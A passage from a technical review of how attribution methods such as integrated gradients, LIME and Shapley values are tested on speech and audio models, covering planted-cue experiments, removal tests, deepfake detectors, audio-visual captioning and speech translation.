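In 2025, Bolaños and colleagues added a cough at a random point in every recording labelled *happy* in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted emotional conversations. Their speech classifier's AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which shows that it had learned to use the coughs. They then silenced or kept random tenths of a second thousands of times and fitted a random forest, a combination of decision trees, to the classifier's outputs. The resulting scores located the coughs with an AUC of 0.92. For one recording, they also explained the output of a model trained without added coughs. The word "great" scored highest, and the cough scored only a little.

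Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, selected training clips in which one sound nearly always came with another, such as cars with male speech or liquids with female speech. To see whether a model had learned the shortcut, they tested it on clips with and without the companion sound. The average of recall for liquids and recall for the other classes fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the speech was missing. But a model trained on dogs with ticking clocks did just as well without the clocks, so it had not learned that shortcut. If the researchers had not run this test, they would have blamed the explanation method for missing the clock.

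The explanations exposed three of the four shortcuts that the models did learn. Other AI models described the top-scoring audio in words, and a language model summarised their descriptions. The missed shortcut was birds with wind, for which the summary mentioned only a "continuous sound", so the failure may lie in the description rather than the scores.

Both studies used perturbation, and nobody seems to have run a planted-cue test of IG on a speech classifier yet. One would not be hard to run with Fluent Speech Commands. A researcher could splice "please" or "now" into copies of the commands, then label every copy with "please" as bedroom and every copy with "now" as kitchen, whatever else the speaker says. Splicing leaves joins in the audio, and the fake-speech detectors show that a model may rely on them. To prevent this, other commands should contain spliced words that don't affect the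 label.

The two checks from the text experiments would come next, followed by IG on new commands. The test would measure how often the added word ranks first, compared with one time in six for random scores on a six-word command. The same recordings could be used to determine whether to sum or average the frames in a word, which baseline to use, and whether IG does better than a single gradient. Repeating the test on several retrained copies of the model would show how much the results vary.

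The researcher should also plant a silent cue, such as half a second of digital silence before the last word. With a silent baseline, IG should miss this cue almost entirely, however strongly the model depends on it. The test also needs at least one shortcut that works only when two words appear together, since IG with the mask-token baseline found single-token shortcuts in BERT far more often than shortcuts that required a pair of tokens.

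## Does the prediction change when the highlighted audio is removed?

To test word scores without planting a cue, a researcher can remove the highest-scoring audio and run the model again. If the model relied on that audio, its confidence in the label should fall. Most numerical evaluations of attribution methods work this way, according to *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021).

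DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text models, defined two measures. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability of the predicted label for the input *x*, and let *r* be the part that the explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

The second name is confusing because a low value is the good result. As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, a faithful selection has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Suppose a model gives *bedroom* a probability of 0.95 for "Turn up the bedroom heat", and two explanations each select one word:

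| Selected word | Probability without it | Probability with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bedroom | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| heat | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The first explanation is better on both measures.

These measures can also distinguish the three invented models to which IG gave identical scores. For "bedroom", both measures are 0 in the either-word model, 1 in the both-words model and 0.5 in the model that adds half a point for each word. Comprehensiveness can be low because another word is enough for the same prediction, as in the either-word model, rather than because the explanation is wrong. Comparing several explanations of one model therefore makes more sense than setting a pass mark.

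Removing the top-scoring parts one after another gives more information. For speech recognition, Ranjan and colleagues remove the highest-scoring frames from the full recording and, in a second test, add the same frames to a masked one. If the attribution method is faithful, accuracy should drop quickly as frames are removed and recover quickly as they are added. They call the resulting curves "complementary proxy evidence" and not proof that the frames are sufficient.

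### Removal creates unfamiliar audio

When zeros replace "bedroom" and the probability falls, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or the sudden gap may have disrupted its processing of the other words. Huang and Chan (2026) describe the same problem for text in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. An input with whole words cut out can be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may not reflect how it handled the full sentence. The sufficiency test creates an even stranger input in speech, since it leaves one word surrounded by silence.

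In wav2vec2-base, removing one word also changes the features computed for the others, because the first layer normalises each channel over the whole recording. If "bedroom" holds half of a channel's energy, silencing it lowers the standard deviation by a factor of √2, so that channel's values for the remaining words are about 41% larger when they reach the next layer. Part of the change in output may come from this rescaling.

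Sarpong and Commey point out that "absent" has more than one meaning. One option is to replace the missing part with a fixed reference value, such as zeros. Another is to average the model's output over real inputs that share the remaining parts, which for this command means other words that people say between "the" and "heat". The two options agree in general only if the parts of the input are independent, and the words of a command are not. Using zeros measures the model's response to a dropout in the recording, while averaging measures how much the word adds to what the other words already suggest.

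### A removal test is itself an attribution method

A test that removes one word and records the change in output has, in effect, given that word a score. Ju and colleagues argue that such a test therefore measures how similar two attribution methods are, and not how faithful either one is. They showed the consequences with three methods on a BERT model that classifies film reviews:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records the change.
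- Marg averages over likely replacements for the word.
- HEDGE fills the rest of the sentence with padding tokens and measures how firmly the model still predicts the label.

They then scored all three methods with tests that differ only in how they alter the text. Higher values are better:

| Alteration in the test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
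| Replace the important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replace the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |

Each attribution method scores best on the removal test that most resembles it. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use removal tests to rank attribution methods, but that is too strict if the question is about one particular alteration. For example, silence is a suitable test of how a voice assistant performs when the microphone cuts out, though the resulting ranking of methods applies only to that question.

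This experiment did not include IG, but IG can benefit in the same way. With a silent baseline, IG divides up the difference between the model's output for the recording and its output for silence, so a test that silences the top-scoring audio replaces it with the same baseline IG used. Grinberg and colleagues avoided this overlap when they tested GradientSHAP by using silence as the baseline and replacing audio with noise in the test.

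### Three deepfake detectors

Staněk and colleagues used IG to form hypotheses about three detectors of synthetic speech, then tested those hypotheses by masking. The detectors (AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS) all take their input from the speech encoder WavLM. The researchers trained each detector together with its own copy of WavLM and evaluated it on ASVspoof 5, a large collection of genuine and fake speech.

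They ran IG on the outputs of all WavLM layers, with average genuine speech as the baseline. They then summed the scores over layers and features to get one score per 20-millisecond frame. A positive score counts towards "fake" and a negative one towards "genuine".

Three researchers with expertise in fake speech spent about 40 hours in total examining 100 recordings. All three detectors had been confidently right about 60 of the recordings and confidently wrong about 20, and the other 20 were borderline. For each detector, the researchers marked the region with the highest scores, gave it a label such as silence, breath or phoneme, and rated how concentrated the scores were.

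They concluded that AASIST mainly uses quiet stretches and background sound, and often treats unusually clean silence as a sign of a fake. CA-MHFA's scores formed short spikes on speech sounds, especially "s" and similar consonants. SLS's scores were spread out, with peaks at unnatural cuts and at word endings without natural reverberation.

Staněk and colleagues summarize these results in words and do not report how often each label occurred or how well the annotators agreed. Their example recording does not fit the pattern. In it, AASIST's main cue was an "s", and SLS's was the end of a word and the silence after it.

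The masking tests covered the entire evaluation set. The main measure is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine recordings. The shares of fakes accepted and of genuine recordings rejected are measured at the original threshold. All figures are percentages:

| Detector | Measure | Unaltered | Silence masked | High-energy phonemes masked | Loudness differences reduced |
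|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | EER | 4.06 | 5.08 | 17.81 | 6.78 |
| | Fakes accepted | 4.06 | 99.99 | 22.41 | 4.61 |
| | Genuine rejected | 4.06 | 0.01 | 8.73 | 8.38 |
| CA-MHFA | EER | 5.26 | 5.32 | 5.17 | 7.67 |
| | Fakes accepted | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.12 | 3.86 |
| | Genuine rejected | 5.26 | 5.19 | 5.20 | 11.93 |
| SLS | EER | 3.98 | 4.54 | 4.03 | 7.32 |
| | Fakes accepted | 3.98 | 47.01 | 5.64 | 4.18 |
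| | Genuine rejected | 3.98 | 0.90 | 3.20 | 9.82 |

#### Masking silence

When silence was masked, AASIST accepted almost every fake, while CA-MHFA's performance hardly changed. This fits the IG results, and Staněk and colleagues regard it as direct validation.

However, the EER rose only from 4.06% to 5.08%, so with a new threshold AASIST would still separate fakes from genuine speech almost as well as before. The mask moved nearly all scores towards "genuine" without changing their order much. Silence affects the level of AASIST's scores, but it may provide little of the information AASIST uses to separate the two classes. Or some of this information may have survived, because the mask kept 10% of each original silent frame.

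The other 90% was the average of silence in genuine recordings. The test therefore removed evidence of a fake and also inserted something typical of genuine speech. Masking with the average silence of fake recordings would be a useful control. If AASIST then rejected nearly everything, the shift would depend on what the mask inserted.

WavLM's Transformer mixes information across positions, so a silent frame in its later layers can also contain information about the surrounding speech. AASIST might therefore be using that information rather than the silence itself. Masking silence in the waveform, before any mixing, would help to separate these explanations.

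#### Masking phonemes

The results of the phoneme test fit the hypotheses poorly. Staněk and colleagues replaced the highest-energy frames with the average of their nearest unmasked neighbours. CA-MHFA, the supposed phoneme detector, then did slightly better, while AASIST's EER more than quadrupled.

They think AASIST's result comes from the edit itself, because the smoothed frames sound unnatural and this leads AASIST to classify recordings as fake. That would explain why the share of genuine recordings it rejected rose from 4.06% to 8.73%. It does not explain the larger change, in which the share of fakes AASIST accepted rose from 4.06% to 22.41%. If the edit made recordings seem fake, that share would have fallen.

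A simpler explanation is that AASIST gets much of its evidence from loud speech, and that the smoothing removed this evidence. Masking loud frames raised the EER by almost 14 percentage points, compared with one point for masking silence. IG was not necessarily wrong. The annotators noted that AASIST's scores were usually scattered across the recording, so the scores may not have fully supported describing AASIST as a detector of background anomalies.

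For CA-MHFA, Staněk and colleagues suggest that the detector switched to consonants and word boundaries that the mask did not cover. That is plausible, because "s" sounds and consonant bursts are usually quieter than vowels, and a mask for high-energy frames could miss many of them. If so, the experiment did not test the hypothesis about CA-MHFA. The best evidence for that hypothesis is indirect, namely that masking silence made no difference.

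#### The other alterations

Reducing the differences in loudness made all three detectors reject more genuine recordings. This matches the annotators' observation that the detectors misclassify heavily compressed genuine speech as fake. IG was hardly necessary for this finding, though, since most of the confident errors involved compressed recordings. Weakening the frequencies between 1,000 and 1,600 Hz raised each detector's EER by only 0.3 to 0.6 points.

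A simple combination of the three detectors had an EER of 3.77%, only slightly better than SLS alone at 3.98%. Detectors that rely on different cues should gain more from being combined, unless they share weaknesses. Staněk and colleagues attribute the small gain to the detectors' shared problem with compression.

None of these masks selected frames by their IG scores. A more direct test would mask each detector's top-scoring frames in every recording, then mask the same number of random frames and compare the damage. This test would need no annotators, and it would show whether the scores identify important frames even when the labels for those frames are wrong.

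### Silencing one source in audio-visual models

Cascone and colleagues also checked whether their attributions for video captions matched the effect of removing the audio or video. They replaced the audio with silence, or the video with black frames, and measured how much the logits of the same caption words fell. The main experiment covered nine models and 300 clips.

For three of the models they also tested other attribution methods. IG was not among them. The two gradient methods were the gradient multiplied by the input, and AttnLRP, which changes the rules for passing gradients backwards through the network. The table gives the correlation between a method's score for each source and the fall in the logit when that source was removed. The last column shows how often the method gave the higher score to the source whose removal lowered the logit more:

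| Model | Method | Correlation, video | Correlation, audio | Right source ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.16 | 51% |
| | AttnLRP | 0.47 | 0.80 | 91% |
| | Cascone and colleagues' method | 0.46 | 0.82 | 91% |
| VideoLLaMA2.1-7B-AV | Gradient × input | 0.15 | 0.00 | 59% |
| | AttnLRP | 0.38 | 0.73 | 79% |
| | Cascone and colleagues' method | 0.30 | 0.78 | 82% |
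| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | Gradient × input | 0.02 | 0.24 | 52% |
| | AttnLRP | 0.20 | 0.14 | 58% |
| | Cascone and colleagues' method | 0.21 | 0.03 | 57% |

The percentages in the last column make the methods look better than they are. For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, removing the video had the larger effect on 85% of the words, so a method that always chose video would score 85%. If the words affected more by removing video and those affected more by removing audio count equally as groups, always choosing video scores 50%, gradient × input 58%, AttnLRP 75% and the method of Cascone and colleagues 76%.

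Gradient × input equals IG with a single step from a zero baseline, so its weak results suggest that IG may also do poorly, but they don't test IG itself. AttnLRP treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, which removes the cancellation that makes gradients from a zero baseline so uninformative in wav2vec2-base. It also changes other rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much this change contributed.

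#### When removal misleads

For Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the audio scores correlated strongly with the effect of silencing but had the same sign as that effect for only 48% of the words. Redundancy between the audio and video explains much of this mismatch. For words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby", silencing the audio lowered the audio's average contribution by 0.66 but raised the video's by 0.69. The average logit therefore barely moved, and a removal test alone would have suggested that the audio did not matter.

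Cascone and colleagues dealt with this by removing the audio both with and without the video present, and averaging the two effects. The agreement in sign then rose to 95%, but the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.48. For a spoken command, the equivalent would be to remove "bedroom" both from the full recording and from one that already lacks "heat".

For MiniCPM-o 4.5, removing the input itself distorted the logits. Silencing the audio raised the average logit of sound words such as "crying" by 2.98, and replacing the audio with faint white noise raised it by 3.54. Removing both audio and video raised the median logit of the caption words from 106.75 to 129.38. Taking away the sound and the picture can hardly give a model better evidence of a crying baby, so these increases must be a response to the unusual input.

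Real sounds worked better than silence as a replacement for the audio. Cascone and colleagues swapped the soundtracks of 25 pairs of clips, so that the video might show one event while the audio contained another. MiniCPM-o 4.5 produced 20 words for events that were present only in the audio. AttnLRP scored the audio higher than the video for all 20, and Cascone and colleagues' own method did so for 18. The same two methods had looked almost worthless on this model when silence replaced the audio. The sample is small, but the contrast suggests that those poor results were largely due to the use of silence.

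### Parkinson's disease

An earlier study, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (2024), applied removal tests to IG itself. Mancini, Paissan and colleagues explained a model that detects Parkinson's disease from recordings of 50 patients and 50 healthy people. The model used the speech encoder HuBERT and was 81% accurate. They computed the scores on spectrograms, with an inverse Fourier transform in front of the model, as Shen and colleagues later did.

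The first two columns of results below resemble sufficiency, because the model receives only the highlighted part of the recording. The last resembles comprehensiveness, because it receives everything else:

| Method | Recordings where confidence rose with the highlighted part alone | Average fall in confidence with that part alone | Fall in output without that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 78.8% | 1.2% | 0.013 |
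| GradientSHAP | 76.6% | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.2% | 1.6% | 0.005 |
| SmoothGrad | 75.1% | 1.9% | 0.004 |
| Saliency | 74.7% | 1.8% | 0.004 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 65.0% | 5.2% | 0.001 |

IG came first in all three columns, but the differences are mostly small. Its 78.8% had a standard deviation of 6.6 points across the ten rounds of testing, and GradientSHAP's 76.6% had a standard deviation of 7.6 points. Mancini and colleagues describe the methods as comparable overall.

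The output hardly changed whether Mancini and colleagues kept only the highlighted part or removed it. They attribute the tiny values in the last column to the small outputs of an uncertain classifier. Redundancy is another possible cause, since Parkinson's disease can affect a person's voice throughout a recording. The model may also respond confidently to masked audio in general. Its confidence rose for most recordings with every method, even though the maps shown for one patient highlight different regions. Random masks could have settled this, but the comparison doesn't include any.

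Mancini and colleagues also trained a new classifier on the attribution maps alone. It reached an accuracy of 89% on IG's maps and 82% on the original spectrograms, which they take as a sign that the maps contain useful information about the disease. However, an attribution map depends on the first model's gradients as well as on the sound, so it can carry traces of that model's decision. The new classifier might have learned those traces instead of signs of Parkinson's disease. Mancini and colleagues also found the maps hard for people to interpret, and they call for explanations that are tied to speech sounds or that doctors can listen to.

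### Making removal tests fairer

How much is removed can affect the result more than which parts are removed. Huang and Chan studied a text-based test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method that assigns higher scores keeps more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, IG kept about 18 words on average and random scores kept about 80. With more of the text kept, the random scores got the better result, 0.132 to 0.089.

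They fixed this by raising all scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the words. Averaged over five datasets, IG then did better than random scores on both language models in the test that keeps important words (0.504 versus 0.427 and 0.458 versus 0.365). In the test that removes them, IG did better on one model (0.864 versus 0.779) and equally well on the other. They used only 16 integration steps, so numerical error may have worsened IG's results.

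For speech, the share should refer to time, because removing "bedroom" takes away four times as many frames as removing "up" in the earlier example. If word *i* lasts *d*ᵢ seconds and has a score *s*ᵢ between 0 and 1, α should satisfy

Σᵢ *d*ᵢ *s*ᵢ^α / Σᵢ *d*ᵢ = π

IG's signed scores would first need to be converted to this range. A negative score could become zero if the test is about support, or a large positive number if it is about influence.

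Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when π was above one half. They could not tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had ranked the top words badly. If speech models behave similarly, a test that keeps only one word of a five-word command may fail to separate a good explanation from a random one.

A second improvement is to compare the effect of removing the highlighted part with the effect of removing other parts. Zhang, Li and Du (2026), in *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence*, mixed everyday sounds from separate recordings, so they could delete one sound and leave the others intact. They asked eight audio language models whether a given sound was present, and measured the log-probability of "present" minus that of "absent". For a mixture of a creaking door and footsteps, Qwen3-Omni-30B correctly reported the door, with a margin of 3.63.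 Deleting the door lowered the margin to 2.87, but deleting the footsteps lowered it to 0.88, even though the door was still there. The first deletion on its own would suggest that the model relied on the door.

Of 18,911 correct answers, 6.3% failed this comparison because the margin without the queried sound was at least as high as at least one margin with it. A test that deleted only the queried sound would have missed 42.5% of these failures. For the command, the same check would remove "turn", "up" and "heat" as well as "bedroom". If "bedroom" has the top score for the location but removing "turn" weakens the location prediction more, the ranking or the removal needs to be checked again.

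Zhang and colleagues also repeated their measurements after restoring each altered mixture to its original loudness, and their main pattern held. This control would make little difference for wav2vec2-base, because its first layer already cancels most changes in overall volume. For that model, it would be better to fill the gap with sound of similar energy, such as another word in the same voice, so that the remaining words stay at the same level.

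Comparisons between groups of recordings also need to account for the model's initial confidence. A probability of 0.99 can fall much further than one of 0.55, so removing audio will usually seem to have a larger effect where the model was more confident. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026), which studies image models, therefore sorts cases by initial confidence and compares only those in the same range. Doing the same for speech models would help to show whether IG's word scores are less faithful for noisy recordings or unfamiliar accents, or whether the model was just less confident in those predictions.

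## Does altering the audio directly answer the question better?

Anyone who wants to know whether a model needs the word "bedroom" can silence it and run the model again. Pastor and colleagues turn this test into a score. Let *f*(*k* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives label *k* for recording *x*, and let *x*ᵢ be the audio of word *i*. The word's leave-one-out score is

*r*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*k* | *x*) − *f*(*k* | *x* with *x*ᵢ silenced)

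They set the word's samples to zero instead of cutting them out, so the recording keeps its length. Computing the score doesn't require gradients or a series of intermediate inputs in which words are only partly present.

On this reading, the score of 0.545 given earlier for "up" in "Turn up the bedroom heat" means that silencing the word lowers the probability of *increase* by about 55 percentage points. The 0.997 for "bedroom" means that silencing that word lowers the probability of *bedroom* from nearly 1 to nearly 0. These drops directly show whether each word is necessary to the prediction, at least when silence replaces it.

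Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. The five scores for the location sum to 1.415, although a probability can't fall by more than 1. Silencing "heat" alone lowers the probability by 0.323, to about 0.68, so "bedroom" can contribute at most 0.68 when "heat" is missing, compared with nearly 1 when it is present. Part of the probability depends on both words, and leave-one-out counts that part twice, once for each word.

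In the object row, silencing "heat" lowers the probability of *heat* by only 0.550, and no other word scores above 0.014. If the model was nearly certain at first, it still gave *heat* a probability of about 0.45 after the word was silenced. It may have predicted *heat* from the rest of the command, or part of the word may have remained audible. Pastor and colleagues took their word boundaries from WhisperX, which typically started words 60 milliseconds late in Zolkepli's comparison. A mask that starts that late would leave the "h" audible.

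### Silencing several words at once

LIME silences random combinations of words and fits a linear model to the results:

probability ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is audible and 0 if it is silent, and the weight *w*ᵢ becomes the word's score. Pastor and colleagues used 1,000 random combinations for each recording. A five-word command has only 32 combinations, so each came up about 31 times on average. Running all 32 once would take less computation and avoid randomness. Random sampling makes sense for longer sentences, which have too many combinations to run them all.

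The Shapley value also uses combinations, but weights them differently. Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026), in *Dr. SHAP-AV*, apply it to models that transcribe speech from sound and lip movements. For *n* words, let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the words in the set *S* are audible. The score of word *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

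The sum runs over every set *S* of words other than word *i*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*.

A small example based on the location scores varies "bedroom" and "heat" and keeps the other three words audible. Suppose the probability of *bedroom* is 1 with both words, 0.68 with only "bedroom" and 0 with only "heat", which roughly matches the published scores. Suppose it is also 0 with neither. "Bedroom" then adds 0.68 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.84. "Heat" adds 0 if it is added first and 0.32 if it is added second, so its value is 0.16. The Shapley values sum to 1, whereas the leave-one-out scores of 1 and 0.32 sum to 1.32. With only two words and equal weight on all four combinations, LIME gives the same values as Shapley.

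Because Shapley values are averages, they can be identical even when the outputs for the separate combinations differ, as with the earlier either-word and both-words models. A researcher who has run all 32 combinations should therefore keep those outputs as well as the five averages.

### How well do word scores predict the effect of silence?

Pastor and colleagues tested their scores on Fluent Speech Commands, on a set of Italian commands called ITALIC, and on acted emotional speech from IEMOCAP. They measured comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and sufficiency, where lower is better. They averaged each over a growing number of top-scoring words and compared the results with random scores:

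| Prediction | Comprehensiveness: leave-one-out | LIME | Random | Sufficiency: leave-one-out | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.623 | 0.638 | 0.299 | 0.161 | 0.165 | 0.483 |
| Object | 0.627 | 0.663 | 0.251 | 0.086 | 0.077 | 0.447 |
| Location | 0.467 | 0.481 | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.338 |
| Intent (Italian) | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.325 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.558 |
| Emotion | 0.507 | 0.484 | 0.274 | 0.310 | 0.264 | 0.454 |

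Both methods clearly beat random scores in every case. LIME does better than leave-one-out in eight of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.05. Comprehensiveness is lower for location, probably because some commands mention no place, and silencing words can't remove the evidence for the label *none*. Emotion has the worst sufficiency, as expected if the evidence lies in the voice throughout the recording.

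The tests are not fully independent of the scores because, as Pastor and colleagues point out, both rely on perturbation. Ju and colleagues criticised this overlap in removal tests generally. So the comparison with random scores shows that some words matter much more than others when silenced, but it doesn't show that the model would respond the same way to another replacement. Filling the gap with noise or another word would make a more independent test.

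Their study with 35 people used the LIME scores. Every participant preferred these to random scores in every example, though random scores are a weak baseline. The average plausibility rating for the Italian commands was 3.37 out of 4, slightly higher than for the English ones.

Averaging scores over a test set can reveal errors that a single recording would not. On Fluent Speech Commands, the word "pause" correctly supported the action *deactivate*, but it also supported *decrease*. A developer could then look for training commands that make the two actions hard to separate.

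### Shapley values for speech language models

A speech language model receives far more audio frames than a sentence has words. *SGPA* (Pozorski, Muszyński and Ganzha, 2026) gives the example of a three-second recording with more than 150 frames. Keeping or silencing each frame gives more than 2¹⁵⁰ combinations, compared with 1,024 for ten words. A 20-millisecond frame also means little to a reader, and silencing one can leave an audible break in the middle of a speech sound.

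Their method therefore groups the audio into words before computing any scores. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained with CTC estimates the boundaries from the transcript. The method then searches a short window around each boundary for the time *t* that minimises

0.8 × *E*(*t*) + 0.2 × *F*(*t*)

where *E* is the energy of the sound and *F* is how quickly its spectrum is changing. This favours quiet, steady moments, where a cut does the least damage. The quietest moment is not always the edge of a word, however, because sounds such as "b" and "t" contain a brief closure that is nearly silent.

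Pozorski and colleagues tried the method on LFM2-Audio-1.5B with 100 short questions and instructions in synthetic voices. For the female voice, the average number of model runs per recording fell from 2,552 to 59, a 43-fold cut, and the time fell from about 30 minutes to just over one. Almost any word-level alignment should save as much, because the number of runs the researchers allow grows with the square of the number of audio parts. Going from about 50 parts to 7 would by itself cut the runs by a factor of roughly (50/7)², or 51. The researchers did not compare refined boundaries with unrefined ones, so the benefit of the refinement is unknown.

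They also did not test faithfulness. They show that using word segments changes how concentrated the scores are, while early parts of the recording still receive much of the total. Part of the change in concentration comes from their measure, which divides the entropy of the scores by the square root of the number of parts. When all the scores are equal, this measure still rises from 0.55 with 50 parts to 0.74 with 7.

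The same team built the method into a software package, *mllm-shap* (Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha, 2026), and report 593 analyses on one consumer graphics card. A spoken sentence with a written answer took about 60 runs and 30 seconds. By default, the package measures how similar the new answer is to the original, so a word scores high when removing it changes the wording of the reply. On 27 inputs short enough for an exact calculation, its best estimator reached over 90% accuracy with 30% of the combinations. The estimates therefore come close to the true Shapley values, but those values may not reflect how the model normally works. Muszyński and colleagues warn against treating them as "ground-truth causal explanations" and have not yet tested whether people find them useful.

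A model can also answer wrongly when the attribution scores fall on the right sounds. In *TRACE*, Morais, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked five audio language models questions about mixtures of everyday sounds, such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. They computed Shapley values for half-second windows and called an answer grounded if the relevant sounds received more attribution per second than the recording as a whole. Between 67% and 73% of the wrong answers were grounded. They conclude that the models often find the evidence but misinterpret it.

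Grounding hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, since 69% to 73% of all answers met the same standard. The standard is also lenient, because random scores would meet it roughly half the time. The estimates were noisy because each was based on about five random orders of 20 windows per question. Morais and colleagues therefore restrict their claims to averages over thousands of questions, and they acknowledge that the results may depend on using silence as the replacement.

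The sign of a score also matters. Cappellazzo and colleagues found that sound still made up 38% to 46% of the total attribution when the noise had ten times the energy of the speech. They summed the absolute values of the scores, so sound that misled the model counted as much as sound that helped it. A share of 40% therefore doesn't show that the model got 40% of its useful evidence from the noisy audio.

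### Models that transcribe or translate

Masking whole words assumes that words are the right units. *SPES* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2024) instead divides the spectrogram into small patches of similar energy, at three levels of detail, with 400 to 600 patches per second of speech. In each of 20,000 runs, it hides a new random half of the patches and records how the prediction of each token changes. A patch's score is the average change over the runs in which it was hidden.

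They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after masking. It measures the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose one sound makes "washroom" seem possible when the speaker says "bedroom". Masking that sound makes the model more certain of "bedroom", but the sound still gets a positive score, as would a sound that supports "bedroom". A signed IG score could distinguish the two sounds.

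In separate runs, SPES hides tokens the model has already written, which helps show which tokens depend little on sound. For instance, the audio scores for "years" were widely scattered, and Fucci and colleagues suggest that the model often predicted the word from a number just before it. Pooled word scores would still rank the spoken words for such a token, even if none of them affected the prediction much.

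SPES was tested on speech recognition by hiding the top-scoring parts of the spectrogram in steps of 5% and measuring the area under the curve of word errors. The maximum is 100, and a higher value means that errors appeared sooner. SPES scored 92.5, compared with 71.4 for a method that hides single points instead of patches and 65.0 for one that covers the speech with noise except in random "bubbles". Using the change in the token's own probability instead of the divergence lowered SPES's score to 87.4. The comparison did not include IG, and the test replaces sound the same way SPES does.

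Using cross-attention takes less computation, because the model already computes these weights to combine the encoder's vectors when its decoder writes a token. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* compared them with SPES scores for English and Italian speech. Averaged over the decoder's layers and attention heads, the weights had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 with the SPES scores. The paper describes this as capturing about half of the input's relevance, but the proportion of variation that two sets of scores share is the square of their correlation, here about 25% to 40%.

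Mixing inside the encoder explains only part of this gap. The paper's second map scores the encoder's output vectors, which are what the attention weights apply to, yet its correlation with attention was still only 0.52 to 0.75.

In the removal test, attention scored 41.2 and the full SPES maps scored 91.3. Reducing the SPES maps to one score per moment lowered their result to 52.9. Hiding 5% of the points in a spectrogram can disrupt every word in a sentence, while hiding 5% of the moments affects only a few words, so this drop doesn't show that scores over time, including word scores, lose most of the information. The fair comparison is between 41.2 for attention and 52.9 for SPES, which still favours SPES.

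### The word or the way it was spoken?

Silencing "bedroom" removes the word, but it also removes the speaker's pitch and loudness and any background noise in that stretch of audio. A high score from either masking or IG doesn't show which of these the model used.

The English sentence "I have become a student" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation must use either "diventata" (feminine) or "diventato" (masculine). *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* scored parts of the spectrogram by how much hiding them shifted the balance between the two forms, a kind of comparison introduced in *The Unheard Alternative* (2025). Hiding between 1% and 20% of the highest-scoring parts reversed the choice of form in 37% to 47% of cases.

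For the more accurate of two types of model, "I" was the top-scoring word in 36% to 46% of the reversed cases, depending on the language, and in 25% to 33% of all cases. The word has no gender. The paper's explanation is that its meaning links "student" to the speaker and its sound supplies the speaker's voice. But "I" may instead score highly because its clear, open vowel is a good sample of anyone's voice, whatever the word means. Testing other words with the same vowel, such as "time", would help to distinguish the two explanations.

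In the same paper, the highest scores lay mostly between 350 and 2,500 hertz, where resonances of the mouth and throat distinguish vowels and differ between speakers. Scores were lower between 80 and 350 hertz, the range that contains the pitch of the voice. A word score would hide this difference because it combines all frequencies.

#### Changing the voice and keeping the words

Pastor and colleagues tested delivery by altering the whole recording. They changed its speed, pitch, echo or noise level by several amounts and averaged the fall in the label's probability. These are the results for "Turn up the bedroom heat":

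| Prediction | Faster | Slower | Lower pitch | Higher pitch | Echo | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| action: *increase* | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| object: *heat* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.29 |
| location: *bedroom* | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Only noise has much effect on the object prediction, while pitch and echo also affect the location prediction. The location prediction began to fail when the speech was 10 decibels louder than the noise, and the object prediction began to fail only when the speech was 1 decibel louder. Averaged over the test set, pitch changes lowered the probabilities by 0.04 to 0.12 and noise lowered them by 0.21 to 0.43.

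These numbers depend on how far each property was changed. Pitch moved by up to five semitones, while the strongest noise was almost as loud as the speech. The larger effect of noise therefore doesn't mean that the model is more sensitive to noise than to pitch.

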